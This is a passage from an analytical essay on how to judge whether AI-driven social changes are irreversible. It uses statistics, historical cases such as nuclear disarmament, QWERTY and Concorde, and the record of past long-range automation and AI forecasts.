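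The forecaster could have avoided part of this problem by publishing the 50% and the 10% separately, as conditional forecasts. Once the government introduces the tax, only the 10% counts, and it scores 0.01. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions because a government told only that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether it could change that chance.

However, the 50% was the actual warning, and nobody can score it once the tax exists. The sceptic's forecast for a world without the tax can't be scored either, so their main disagreement stays unresolved. Conditional forecasts often have this problem. Karger and colleagues asked for a separate forecast of participation for each of six policies, assuming the United States adopted only that one of the six by the end of 2026. At most one of those conditions can come true, so at least five of the forecasts can never be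 scored. Publishing conditional forecasts also doesn't remove reflexivity, because they can still influence whether the government acts and how firms prepare.

Asking about many countries would help, since some would introduce the tax and others wouldn't, but they wouldn't choose at random. Suppose the ten countries where jobs are disappearing fastest tax AI, and participation collapses in four of them. Among twenty safer countries without the tax, it collapses in two. The rate is 40% with the tax and 10% without it, even if the tax prevented a collapse in four of the first ten countries. A forecaster who predicted both rates exactly would deserve an excellent score, but it would be wrong to conclude from those rates that the tax destroys jobs.

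## How could anyone tell that a change is irreversible?

A statistician in 2051 can check whether participation collapsed by 2050, but not whether the collapse is permanent, because a collapse that people will undo in 2090 looks the same in 2051 as one they will never undo.

If a change has the same chance h of being reversed each year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. If h is 11%, the chance of surviving 25 years is 0.89²⁵, or about 5%. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis only if their observations would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if it were true. By that standard, 25 years of survival rule out only yearly reversal rates above about 11%. A change that has lasted 25 years could therefore still have a yearly reversal rate of about 11%, which would give it only about a 5% chance of lasting another 25.

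| Years the change has lasted | Highest yearly chance of reversal still compatible | Chance of lasting another century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Almost zero |
| 25 | 11% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% |

The first row matters because a change that arrives in 2045 will be only six years old in 2051.

The fact that a change has lasted is still some evidence that it is permanent. For example, an observer might give a new change a 20% chance of being permanent and, if it isn't, a 3% chance of being reversed each year. A reversible change would then have a 47% chance of lasting 25 years, so if the change does last that long, the observer should raise the 20% to about 35%.

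Several countries would provide evidence faster than one. If 20 countries went through the same change and none reversed it in 25 years, that would make 500 country-years without a reversal, which rules out yearly reversal rates above 0.6%. But this calculation assumes the countries are independent. If all 20 rent their AI from the same two companies, or each keeps using it only because the others do, they provide closer to one country's worth of evidence than 20.

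The yearly chance of reversal probably won't stay constant either. It may fall as people forget the old ways of working, or rise as resentment builds. Knowing which requires understanding what holds the change in place, which can't be learned by counting the years it has lasted.

### Can statistics separate lasting shifts from temporary ones?

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. In its simplest form, it concerns how much of a shock carries over from one year to the next:

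x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + e(t)

Here x is the gap between a quantity, such as participation, and its normal level, e is a new shock, and ρ is the fraction of the gap that remains a year later. After 25 years, 7% of a shock is left if ρ is 0.9, and 47% is left if ρ is 0.97. If ρ is 1, the shock is permanent, and economists say the series has a unit root.

In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long American economic series for a unit root, a property that means the effects of shocks never fully fade. They could not reject a unit root in any series except unemployment, which seemed to show that most shocks to the economy are permanent. But Cerra, Fatás and Saxena explain in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* that such tests have low power, meaning they often miss a real tendency to return to normal.

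A rough calculation shows that 25 yearly figures are too few to detect a slow recovery reliably. If ρ is really 0.9, 93% of a shock disappears within 25 years. The standard error of an estimate from those years is about √((1 − 0.9²)/25), or 0.09. The usual test rejects a unit root only if the estimate is at least about three standard errors below 1, which here means about 0.74 or lower. The true value is only about one standard error below 1, so the test will usually miss the recovery. Economists would need well over a century of data to have an even chance of detecting it.

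Using monthly instead of annual figures for a 25-year period would hardly help show whether a change is irreversible, even though it would raise the number of observations from 25 to 300. Perron and Shiller, in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, found that the power of two standard tests often depends more on how many years the data cover than on how many observations there are. Mueller and Watson (2006), in *Testing Models of Low-Frequency Variability*, needed only 13 weighted averages to capture almost all the movements in postwar American data with cycles longer than eight years, regardless of how often the data were measured. The number of averages grows in proportion to the years covered, so a 25-year series would yield about six.

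Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, doubted that postwar data could ever show whether shocks to output are permanent. Permanent and temporary shocks differ only in how they affect the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and the two economists found it hard to believe that "a mere 40 years of data" contained any evidence on that. Diebold and Senhadji (1996), in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again*, objected that this view had become a lazy consensus and that tests over long spans can be informative. Their results suggest that shocks to American output do fade, though very slowly. They may well be right, but a generation is shorter than the 40 years that Christiano and Eichenbaum thought too few.

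A single large shift, which economists call a structural break, makes the tests harder to interpret. Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that one break in an otherwise stable trend can make every shock look permanent. When he allowed for a break at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock, he could reject the unit root. If powerful AI arrived in 2040, economists could treat it as another break, but by 2050 they would have only ten yearly figures from after it, too few to tell a permanent change from a long but temporary one.

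The choice of model can also determine whether a change looks permanent. In one well-known model of the American economy, a typical recession lowers GDP permanently by about 3%. When other researchers later added a term that lets output bounce back after a recession, most of the permanent loss disappeared. In other countries the bounce was very small.

Temporary causes can also have permanent effects, a phenomenon economists call hysteresis. They began to use the word for business cycles in the 1980s, when European unemployment stayed high long after the shocks that had raised it. People who are out of work for years miss the experience that would make them employable. More recently, Cerra and colleagues recount, GDP in rich countries stayed far below its earlier trend for over a decade after the financial crisis. If AI had this kind of effect, switching it off would not restore the earlier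 state.

Even a perfect test for a unit root would not show whether people could reverse a change. A series with a unit root has no tendency to return to its earlier level by itself, but an equal shock in the other direction, such as a successful jobs programme, would cancel the first one. A change might also be irreversible when there is no unit root. If labour-force participation fell to 30% and dropped back there after every attempt to raise it, economists would find no unit root in the data from after the fall, because participation would keep returning to its new level.

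### Changes that have lasted

Historical cases are more useful than these tests when somebody tried to reverse the change. Electricity is less informative than it seems because no country has seriously tried to abolish it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are surely right that doing so would be catastrophic, but electricity's continued use mostly shows that people want it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, think that people could in a limited sense uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual objection to abolishing them. Designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The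 laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of what they knew.

The United States began to lose some of its knowledge of nuclear weapons in the 1990s. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) reports that after the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in the weapons, officers had less reason to make a career in them, and the weapons laboratories lost expertise. The government then acted to stop the decline. In the terms Ritchie uses, a decline is weak when people stop using a technology but keep everything needed to revive it, and strong when the materials are gone and the people who knew how to use them have left. The American decline was still weak, so the government could reverse it.

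Ritchie doubts that disarmament can ever be completely irreversible, because a state determined to rebuild its weapons whatever it took would probably succeed. He therefore looks at how far a state has lost both the capacity and the intent to go back. A country might lose the intent but keep every skill it needs. Britain, for example, would find a return to slavery unthinkable.

The QWERTY keyboard has outlasted the problem it was designed to solve. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that its inventor arranged the keys to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that rival machines soon avoided jams in other ways. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Then touch typing spread, and its teachers used QWERTY from the beginning. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY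 machines. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

David thinks the industry settled on the wrong system. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which August Dvorak's alternative layout made typists so much faster that retraining them paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any other. The Navy's experiments are weak evidence. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that explains the layout's advantages, concedes that they were biased at best and fabricated at worst. David later argued in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics of path dependence had misunderstood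 what it implies for policy, but that argument doesn't make the Navy's figures more reliable.

David argues that typists and employers stayed with a worse layout because nobody could arrange for everyone to switch, while Liebowitz and Margolis argue that switching wasn't worth the trouble. QWERTY's long life is consistent with both explanations. How long a change lasts is therefore good evidence that it is irreversible only when somebody had a strong reason to go back, tried, and failed.

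### Changes that people have undone

Inequality that has lasted for generations can still be reduced. Before the First World War, the richest tenth of people in Britain owned roughly nine-tenths of all private wealth, and an observer in 1910 could have taken the long history of inequality as proof that it was permanent. By the 1980s their share was below two-thirds. Inflation, high taxes and the spread of home ownership contributed to the fall, but so did two very destructive world wars.

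Supersonic passenger flight lasted less than 28 years. When British Airways retired Concorde in October 2003, the trip between London and New York went back from about three and a half hours to about seven. Going back was easy because ordinary airliners, and the crews and airports they needed, were still in use. Bringing supersonic travel back is much harder, because the remaining Concordes are in museums and most of the people who designed them have retired or died. In Ritchie's terms, subsonic flight had not declined at all when Concorde stopped flying, but supersonic flight has since gone into strong decline.

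Under the definition in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017), a technology is reversible if people can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable results. Italy closed its last nuclear reactors in 1990, after a referendum. Germany, which got about three-tenths of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000, closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Both countries met the first condition, but they still have radioactive waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years.

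Bergen also draws on David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, who listed features that make a technology hard to change. They include complex infrastructure, long construction times, very large units and high capital costs. AI data centres have several of these features, and nuclear power has all of them. Germany could still give up nuclear power because other power stations could supply the same grid. Doing so would be far harder for France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Collingridge's features therefore help to predict how hard it will be to give up a technology, but they don't show that it is impossible.

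The surveyed economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress don't by themselves imply permanent change. The United States has had similar levels of labor force participation and inequality before, and moved away from them. Karger and colleagues add that the expected growth resembles that of the years after the Second World War, which didn't last either. But these precedents don't guarantee a recovery, because participation rose last time when employers wanted more workers, and employers with very capable AI might not want more.

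### What should people examine instead?

The historical cases suggest five questions people can ask as soon as a change has happened, without waiting decades to see if it lasts.

| Question | A sign that people could undo the change | A sign that they could not |
|---|---|---|
| What would undoing it require? | One decision, such as retiring a fleet | Millions of people changing their habits together |
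| Who could do it? | Voters, courts or others who don't profit from the change | Only those who profit from it |
| What would it cost? | Slower flights or dearer electricity | Mass deaths, as with abolishing electricity |
| Do the skills and institutions of the alternative survive? | People still use it, or could soon revive it | The equipment is gone and nobody alive has done the work |
| Have people tried? | Some have succeeded | Determined attempts have failed |

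The need for many people to act together makes a change harder to reverse but does not always make it irreversible. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that a railway is reluctant to change the width of its track unless neighbouring lines do the same, which makes conversion harder to organise as well as expensive. But in 1886 the railways of the American South agreed on a date and converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

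To judge whether a disused technology can return, Ritchie suggests looking at four things: materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. A technology can return after long disuse if all four still exist, even if nobody has connected them for years. Reviving it becomes much harder once they start to disintegrate. The same check works for human practices that AI displaces. A court system that had moved to AI judges could go back more easily if it still had courtrooms, experienced lawyers, a law that allowed human judges, and a public that valued human judgment.

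Failed attempts to reverse a change are the most direct evidence that it is irreversible, but only if people made a serious effort. If a town council briefly tries to work without AI and gives up, that is weak evidence. If nobody has tried, we don't know whether the change can be reversed.

Turning the answers into a score would be a mistake, because a single obstacle can be enough to make a change practically irreversible. If nobody can make a ruler switch off a surveillance system, for example, the system is practically irreversible for everyone but the ruler, even if switching it off would cost nothing.

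### A profession that stops training beginners

A hypothetical country has 40,000 lawyers who each work for 40 years, with 1,000 retiring and 1,000 starting each year. In 2030, law firms stop taking trainees because AI does the work that beginners used to learn from. In 2050 the country still has 20,000 lawyers, all with at least 20 years' experience.

To undo the change, the country would have to train lawyers again. Suppose training takes five years and each experienced lawyer can teach two people at a time. If the country starts in 2050, 15,000 of its lawyers will have at least five working years left. By 2055 it will have those 15,000 plus 30,000 new ones, more than it had originally. If it waits until 2060, only 5,000 lawyers will be able to finish the training, and they will produce 10,000 new ones. Those 10,000 can then train others, but the profession won't regain its original size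 until about 2075. If the country waits until about 2065 or later, no lawyer from before the change will have five working years left, and it will have to rebuild the practical side of the profession largely from books, recordings and AI.

On these assumptions, the change would be in weak decline at the end of the generation and would become much harder to reverse 15 years later. An observer in 2051 who knew only that law firms hadn't hired a trainee for two decades could easily call the change irreversible too soon.

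The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that experienced lawyers keep their skills, since many might spend those 20 years approving what AI had written. It would be better to count only the lawyers who had recently prepared a case without AI. Law schools and professional examinations might also disappear before the skills do, because a school without applicants can close within a few years.

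Finding someone who could reverse the change is harder than working out how to do it. A single firm has little reason to pay for training if the new lawyer can then leave for a competitor. David makes the same point about typists, noting that the Navy, not an ordinary employer, ran the retraining experiment. A government or a professional body could spread the cost by charging every firm a levy. That cost would include five years of pay for people whose work AI could do more cheaply. Clients might also refuse to use these lawyers afterwards, in which case the country could restore the skills but not the profession.

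Current evidence falls far short of this scenario. Karger and colleagues report that American research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% fall in the employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers. If law firms' yearly intake of trainees were 13% smaller, the profession in the example would eventually shrink from 40,000 to 34,800 and could easily train more. Wages in the exposed occupations rose, which suggests that firms were relying on fewer, more experienced people. For the last question in the table, it would be useful to see what happens when firms that stopped hiring beginners try to start again.

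### What if nearly every country adopts AI at once?

Permanent changes can have causes other than AI, and the evidence on young workers shows how hard it is to separate AI's effects from those of other causes. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may have caused the fall. But AI could also reduce hiring at firms that don't use it, because they lose customers to firms that do or put off hiring until they know what AI will be able to do. If AI reduced hiring by 20% at firms that used it and by 15% at firms that didn't, comparing the two groups would show a difference of only 5 percentage points.

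Comparing countries runs into the same difficulty if nearly all of them adopt AI within a few years. The few that don't may be unusually poor or isolated, and AI will still affect them through trade. If a country adopts AI five years late, researchers can use it during those years to estimate how the others might have developed without AI. That is enough to measure early effects, but once the country catches up, researchers can no longer use it to find out whether the effects last.

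Countries that adopt AI and later restrict it would give the best evidence of whether a change is permanent. If one of them got its old jobs back, others presumably could too, unless it had some special advantage. If no country tried this, researchers might know that AI had caused the change but not whether anyone could undo it.

The cause of a change may also differ from what keeps it in place. In the lawyers' case, AI ends the training, but by 2070 the shortage of teachers would prevent it from resuming even if every AI system disappeared. Evidence in 2070 that AI no longer affected hiring would therefore not show whether the profession could recover.

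### What is it worth to be able to go back?

Governments and firms have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can know which of its effects are permanent. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more have a reason to delay a choice they can't undo, even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the idea for business investment. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle on which people pay extra to stay flexible while they gather information.

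Suppose a government is deciding whether to replace its benefits offices with AI. If it goes ahead now and can't undo the change, it has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 120. It could instead wait for a trial to show whether it would gain or lose, and go ahead only if the result was good, but it would lose 10 by waiting. If it goes ahead now and can undo the change, the possible loss falls to 20.

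- Commit with no way back: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12
- Wait and learn: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- Commit with a way back: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52

With no way back, the government should wait, although committing has a positive expected value. With a way back, it should commit now.

In practice, the government won't be sure whether it could undo the choice. If the probability that it could is r, committing is worth 12 + 40r, which exceeds the 50 from waiting only if r is above 95%. If waiting meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, the government should commit once r passed 45%. How sure it needs to be that it can go back therefore depends heavily on how much would be lost by waiting. Waiting can itself do lasting harm, for instance to people whom a better system would have helped.

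Waiting is also worthwhile only if the government learns something. If it learned nothing from the trial, waiting would leave it with 12 − 10 = 2. In Collingridge's dilemma, people can change a technology most easily when it is new, but often learn about its effects only after it has become part of everyday life. A trial in one region can reveal mistakes in individual decisions, but it probably can't show what happens when no office in the country has staff who remember how to do the work.

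Some losses are also hard to include in such a calculation. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes option value from a second meaning of the word, the loss of something distinctive or even unique. A government can price wrongly refused benefits and repay them with interest, but it would be much harder to say how many points out of 120 to assign to the loss of a language's last speakers.

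Keeping a way back also costs money, because the government would have to pay some staff to go on handling claims without AI, perhaps for decades. In the example, committing with a way back is worth only 2 more than waiting, so the government should wait for the trial if the staff cost more than 2. If it has already committed, it should be willing to pay up to 40 to keep those staff.

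## How have forecasts a generation ahead turned out?

Economists, scientists and activists have predicted for about a century that machines would soon do most human work. Six well-known forecasts of this kind have reached their dates or soon will. They show how such forecasts go wrong, but not how often, because people remember forecasts for being striking.

### Forecasts that people would work less

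In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be "between four and eight times as high as it is to-day". Output per person has since grown more than fourfold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. With four years left, his prediction looks right, even though he assumed no important wars.

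Keynes was right about how much people would be able to produce, but he also thought they might share out the remaining work through "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". British workers now average about 32 hours, down from roughly 47. At today's productivity, about seven hours a week would earn the average income of 1930, and 15 hours would earn about twice that. But most people wanted to buy more or had employers who offered only full-time jobs, and they took much of their extra free time as longer schooling and retirement.

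In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It described a system of "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor" and asked the government to guarantee everyone an income. The committee set no deadline, because it thought the change had already begun. Over the next 20 years American employment rose from 69 million to 105 million. The committee had mistaken the effect of weak demand for the effect of machines. Unemployment fell from above 5% in 1964 to 3.5% by 1969, after tax cuts and military spending raised demand.

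Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013) is harder to score. They wrote that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk", meaning that those jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations.

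Employment has grown since then. Frey and Osborne's model gave accountants a 94% chance of automation, yet the United States had about a fifth more of them by 2023. Frey and Osborne were forecasting what computers would be able to do, and they said they weren't predicting how many jobs would disappear, so this growth doesn't refute their estimate. Their forecast also runs until 2033, so it remains open. Journalists who turned the 47% into a forecast of unemployment have been wrong so far. The estimate may still prove too high, because the method treats each occupation as a single unit. When researchers for the OECD looked at the separate tasks within each job in 2016, they put only 9% of jobs at high risk.

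In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". 48% said yes and 52% said no. American unemployment was lower in 2025 than in 2014, and millions more people had jobs, so the majority was probably right. But the question didn't specify a country or a way to count displaced jobs. Employment could also have grown for other reasons while AI destroyed more jobs than it created, so it's uncertain which group was right, even though the question set a clear date.

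### Forecasts that machines would match people

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines could not do this by 1985 and still cannot. Early programs had proved theorems and solved puzzles, and Simon expected other human abilities to follow, but seeing, walking and common sense turned out to be much harder for computers than logic.

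Simon did not expect mass unemployment, however, arguing that people would move to whatever work they did relatively best. He was badly wrong about the machines, which weren't built, so nobody could test his reasoning about jobs, even though his conclusion was roughly right.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Those 30 years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The forecast is almost impossible to score because it predicts only the "means". GPT-4 was not superhuman in general, but a defender of Vinge could say that the means already existed and that companies only had to build larger systems.

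Vinge gave a clearer range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence itself, writing "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That forecast is still open, and so is his claim that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Of these six authors' forecasts, only that claim clearly implies irreversible change.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a less selective sample of 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. A date that far ahead is near enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired by then. If each new group of forecasters also predicts 15 to 25 years, the predicted date keeps moving later.

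Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Many people have repeated this finding, but it came from a spreadsheet error, which the researcher Katja Grace found in 2016. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with her. Their data are evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive a certain number of years after they make the prediction, but not that expertise is useless.

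More recently, the expected date has stopped receding. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus have moved from about 50 years away to about five. The failures before 2012 are a good reason to distrust a date based on a general feeling that AI is a couple of decades away, but a weaker reason to distrust one based on measured progress.

### Why do old forecasts teach so little?

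A fairer test would score thousands of old forecasts, including the dull ones. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such tests when he reviewed long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy in 2019. He found a few studies of large collections of forecasts, all with serious flaws, and paid for a new one that was also hard to learn from. Besides vague wording, missing probabilities and weak incentives, he ran into three other problems.

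The data needed to check a forecast may be missing. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even when some forecasters clearly do better than others, it is hard to find out why. They may have used a better method or known more to begin with. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning methods to forecasters at random, but hardly anyone has done so and then waited ten years or more for the results.

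It is also unclear how far the past record applies to today's forecasters. Many of them have practised estimating probabilities and know to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Few forecasters in the 1960s had learned to do either. This could make today's forecasts better, but it is no reason to assume that they are.

Some old forecasts were precise enough to score, but people can still disagree about how well they did. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 about five years later. The forecast was good for a climate scientist who wanted to know the direction and rough size of the change, but wrong if the question was whether the level would reach 380 by 2000.

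### What did experts foresee 25 years ahead?

Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's studies came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock once wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or the economy ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". In 1988 and 1997 he also asked a few people for forecasts as far as 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them.

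Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They also asked the 1997 group how likely borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. Forecasters counted as experts on a subject if they had worked on it professionally. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group were experts on borders.

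The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last two columns are baselines. One uses a probability of zero for every change. The other uses the share of changes that later happened as the probability for every change, though nobody could have known that share at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" | Later frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
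| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Both groups beat both baselines over 25 years on both subjects, so some skill is possible in forecasting a generation ahead.

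The proliferation experts scored well without over-predicting proliferation. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. Their advantage was also larger in the 25-year forecasts than in the 5-year ones, as measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a forecaster ranked a randomly chosen country that changed above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The experts' figure fell from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

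However, these results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. On average, experts had given North Korea a 72% chance of becoming one within 25 years, and non-experts 52%. By a rough calculation, if North Korea had never tested a bomb, the experts' lead over 25 years would have been about 0.01 instead of about 0.03. The significance tests also understate the uncertainty, because they treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, even though Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 settled five of them at once.

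Luck could have helped the experts too. They gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, slightly more than the non-experts did. Tetlock and colleagues checked how the experts' lead would have changed if Iran had built a bomb, and found that it would have grown a little. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built bombs too, the lead would have shrunk a little.

Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and had to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding makes little difference to Brier scores, since someone who says 0% instead of 3% about an event that doesn't happen improves their score by less than 0.001. But it erases the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one, which matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with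 more time.

Averaging people's forecasts helped most over the longest period, 25 years. The average beat most individual forecasters, probably because many of their errors were random and partly cancelled out.

### Why was proliferation the easy case?

Tetlock and colleagues chose both of these slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, but expertise helped on only one of them. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues), a reply to commentators, they adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that experts do better when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already understands them.

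To build a bomb, a country needs engineers, nuclear material, and leaders who think it is worth the sanctions. An expert in 1997 could check these conditions for North Korea and Japan and reach very different answers for the two countries. The non-experts seem to have relied more on a simple theory that threatened countries will want a bomb if they can build one, and they gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan higher probabilities than the experts did. Borders change for many more reasons, and somebody who understands secession in Canada may know little about Ethiopia.

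AI forecasts include both kinds of question. Chip supply and company investment have fairly regular causes, and specialists can probably forecast them better than other people can. Whether a parliament keeps its powers after AI has taken over most office work depends on the country's politics, as border changes do. In one respect this is harder to forecast than border changes, because borders have changed many times before, while no country has yet automated most of its work. The study is therefore better evidence that people can forecast some causes of social change than that they can forecast its results.

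### How well do simple models forecast 25 years ahead?

Economic forecasters have far more data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested simple statistical models on 136 series covering ten economic variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries over about 150 years. Each model used at least 48 years of data to produce a range meant to have a 68% chance of containing the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Lunsford and West then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise.

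The best simple model depended on the variable. Growth in output per person tends to return to a normal level, so Lunsford and West used a model in which part of each year's gap from that level carries over to the next. For interest rates and other variables that can drift for decades, the best model was a random walk, which uses the latest value as its central forecast and gives a wider range the further ahead the forecast is. The table shows how often the ranges contained the actual outcome in the median series.

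| Kind of variable | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to return to a normal level | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Can drift for decades | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The 25-year results are good on average but vary widely between series. In a quarter of the series that can drift, the forecast ranges contained the actual outcome 39% of the time or less. Lunsford and West call the best models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none of them at 50. Even a 150-year series has only about four separate 25-year periods after its first 48 years of data, so the test is less thorough than the number of series suggests.

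A range can also contain the outcome just because it is wide. For the variables that can drift, the random walk's typical 25-year range was more than six times as wide as the range from a model that treated each year as independent of the last. A forecast that interest rates will probably average between 0% and 10% is well calibrated but not very useful.

These models use no information about technology. They assume that the next 25 years will vary about as much as past decades did, and for growth this worked tolerably well through the spread of electricity, the Second World War and the arrival of computers. That record is a good reason to start from a low probability of explosive growth, but other evidence could justify changing it, since a model based only on the past would give the same range for 2051 whether or not machines could do all human work. The study's ten variables didn't include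 labour force participation or labour's share of income, so it provides no evidence of how well such models would have forecast those.

### Have people expected too much of AI, or too little?

Simon overestimated how fast AI would progress, but most recent forecasters have underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

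The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

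Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its old rate, but it didn't. He also misread how test scores rise. On a typical curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects the same two-point gain from 10% will predict 12%, which is much too low.

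Errors in forecasts for 2025 alone were less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey by the group AI Digest, half of it on tests related to AI research and half on real-world effects. Respondents expected AI to reach 88% on a test of fixing real software bugs by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. One respondent, who scored the results for the blog Planned Obsolescence, was also somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

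Some people expected far too much. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with their outcomes, marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but OpenAI announced a solution only about nine months after the deadline, so his forecast was much closer than the typical researcher's.

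The forecasts that Todd scored looked at most a few years ahead. One influential AI forecast covered a generation, and people can already check parts of it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies could afford to train a transformative AI, and her median was about 2050. She projected how much companies would spend, how cheap computing would become and how quickly algorithms would improve. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander. According to Alexander, Cotra came close on spending and computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%.

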